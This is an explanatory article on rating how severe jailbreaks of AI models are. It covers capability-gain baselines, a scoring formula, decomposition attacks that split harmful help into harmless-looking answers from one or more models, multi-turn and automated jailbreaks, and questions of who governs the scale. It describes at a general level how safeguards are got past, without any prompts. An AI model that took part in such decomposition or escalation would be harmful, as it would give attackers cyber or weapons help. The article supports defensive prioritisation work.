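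For capability scope, a technique scores 0 if it works for only one action or target, and 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. The requirement for a 3 is much lower than FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak, and a technique could meet it but fail on most requests.

The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still be harmful. The score means that developers should deal with it through ordinary measures, such as enforcing their usage policies. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

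### Measuring against what is already available

Both Anthropic and the Forum assume that a jailbreak is serious only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. If an attacker can get equivalent help from another model, an emergency fix to this one achieves little and may produce false positives for defenders.

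Anthropic uses similar reasoning to decide what Fable 5 should do without a jailbreak. It aims to stop the model from searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, and regards finding easier ones as low-risk. As other models improve, more of this work becomes low-risk, and an output that once counted as a safeguard failure may no longer count as one.

Anthropic makes exceptions to this reasoning. For example, it prohibits help with denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic, even though anyone can buy them on the black market. The Forum gives a jailbreak that helps with these attacks as an example of low capability gain, unless the model can mount a better attack than the ones on sale. A jailbreak can therefore get the lowest rating even if it makes a model do something its developer never wants it to do. Low capability gain is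 a reason to deal with other jailbreaks first, but it does not show that the safeguards worked.

The choice of baseline matters most when several models have similar abilities. Let $C_i$ be how much an attacker can do with jailbroken model $i$, and $C_j$ how much with each alternative. The gain is then

$$G_i = \max\left(0,\ C_i - \max_{j\ne i} C_j\right)$$

Suppose two companies' models each give an attacker 70 points of ability once jailbroken, and every other tool gives at most 20. Each jailbreak is rated zero because it adds nothing to what the attacker could do with the other model. The rating correctly shows that neither company can reduce the attacker's ability by fixing only its own model, but it is misleading because fixing both models would cut that ability from 70 points to 20.

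A grader could avoid this by leaving out alternatives that their developers can still fix. Both jailbreaks would then have a gain of 50. The baseline would still include tools that nobody can withdraw, including ordinary software and open-weight models people have already downloaded.

If someone released an unguarded open-weight model worth 60 points, the gain from each company's jailbreak would fall to 10. The drop would reflect a real change, because fixing the two hosted models would no longer take much away from attackers. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* applies similar reasoning to Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. It agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, partly because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws.

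Not everyone can easily use a published model, though. Running it may require expensive hardware, and removing its safeguards may require skill. A novice may therefore still gain a lot from a hosted model they can use immediately. Graders need to choose an attacker as well as a set of tools, because the same jailbreak can have zero gain for an expert and a large gain for a beginner.

Cheap jailbreaks of hosted models raise a similar problem. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost only about $58 in FAR.AI's tests. If the baseline includes any model that an attacker can jailbreak this cheaply, Grok's weak safeguards lower the rating of jailbreaks of better-protected models. However, this applies only to tasks that Grok can perform, and the cost of jailbreaking a model does not measure its ability.

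FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, but it uses this to argue for stronger safeguards everywhere. It has published a minimum standard, a set of attacks that a leading model should withstand. The attacks use public techniques that other developers already defend against, so a company that fails the standard can't excuse itself by pointing to a weaker competitor. The standard doesn't measure how urgent a new finding is, so it would complement a severity score rather than replace it.

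Even a good baseline goes out of date. Tom's Hardware notes that a 0 in 2026 will probably mean something different from a 0 in 2028. Someone comparing average ratings from those two years could not tell whether safeguards or the alternatives had improved. The Frontier Model Forum had encountered the same difficulty when setting risk thresholds for models, and its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that companies might need to settle together.

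Each rating would be easier to check if it came with a date, a list of the alternatives to the jailbreak, and the results of testing them on the same tasks. The grader could still withhold the jailbreak itself. Other researchers could repeat the comparison when a new model came out, and a developer could not lower a rating merely by asserting that similar help was available elsewhere.

### When no single answer carries the gain

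Decomposition is hard to rate because each answer may be harmless and easy to find elsewhere. If a grader scores the answers separately, each gets a capability gain of zero, and under Anthropic's draft the scoring ends there. The attacker may still be able to do something new with the full set of answers.

Parts of Anthropic's draft could help. It notes that harm may depend on completing several steps and that a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. It also allows a higher level for jailbreaks that become materially worse when combined with other open findings. But a harmless answer that the safeguards correctly allowed is not a finding, so there may be nothing to combine. It is also unclear whether a level can still be raised once a score of zero has ended the scoring.

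A better approach is to treat the whole set of answers as one finding. The grader would measure what the attacker's other tools could do with those answers and subtract what they could do without them. This can distinguish a serious decomposition from one that gives the attacker nothing. In Jones and colleagues' tests with deliberately flawed code, Claude 3 Opus's harmless-looking answers would count for about 40 percentage points of the combined success rate. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, GPT-5's answers added nothing to Qwen3-235B's score, while Gemini 2.5's added 12 points.

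Rating a jailbreak becomes harder if it combines answers from several companies' models. Each company can test only what its own model supplied, and may find that this adds little. A coordinator that received all the answers could rate the combination, but would then have to decide which company should act. 0DIN's formula does not solve this problem either, because it counts how many vendors a technique works on. A technique that needed harmless answers from three vendors might count as affecting none of them.

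Other ways of spreading a request mainly change the scores for effort. Resilient Cyber reproduced the outline that preceded Anthropic's draft, in which a jailbreak scores low for ease of weaponization if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works within a try or two. A manual escalation over many turns would therefore rate below a prompt that anyone can paste. If someone wrote an agent to run the conversation, the human effort would fall and the score should rise, even though the model and its safeguards had not changed.

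The Forum's ease-of-deployment score similarly ranges from 0, if knowledgeable people have to steer the attack, to 3, if a novice can start an automated one with little effort. A multi-agent attack may score high on ease of deployment but low on ease of discovery if finding the technique took a lot of computing power. Once the finder shares the software, both scores could be high. Developers therefore need to revise a rating when an attack tool appears, as well as when the baseline changes.

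### What a common score leaves out

None of the three rating systems scores what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but a disaster in a model that can act by itself on a company's production systems. Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences also implies that these connections matter. A developer can rate the technique once for everyone, but each business that uses the model has to work out what an attacker could reach through it.

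Businesses often skip that step with software flaws. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that gives more weight to circumstances. A newer system predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The three jailbreak systems make no such prediction. They rate how easily attackers could use a technique, but not whether anyone is using it.

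Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It would prefer that an existing industry body take over the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, but the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the outcome. An outside owner would be most useful for choosing the baseline, since developers benefit from overestimating what attackers can already do. That owner would need access to the models and the jailbreaks, which companies might not want to give.

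Anthropic's and the Forum's scales cover only cybersecurity, where a grader can run several models on the same code and compare the results. Neither would rate the GAO's attack plans or the chemical-weapons jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI. Extending the scales to biology or chemistry would take more than new examples, because Anthropic gives its top capability-gain score only for expert-level help, whereas with biological weapons a jailbreak that made a novice competent could be the greater danger. Measuring a novice's gain safely would require controlled trials on harmless tasks. These could take months, but a developer has to decide how to respond to a working jailbreak the day it receives the report.
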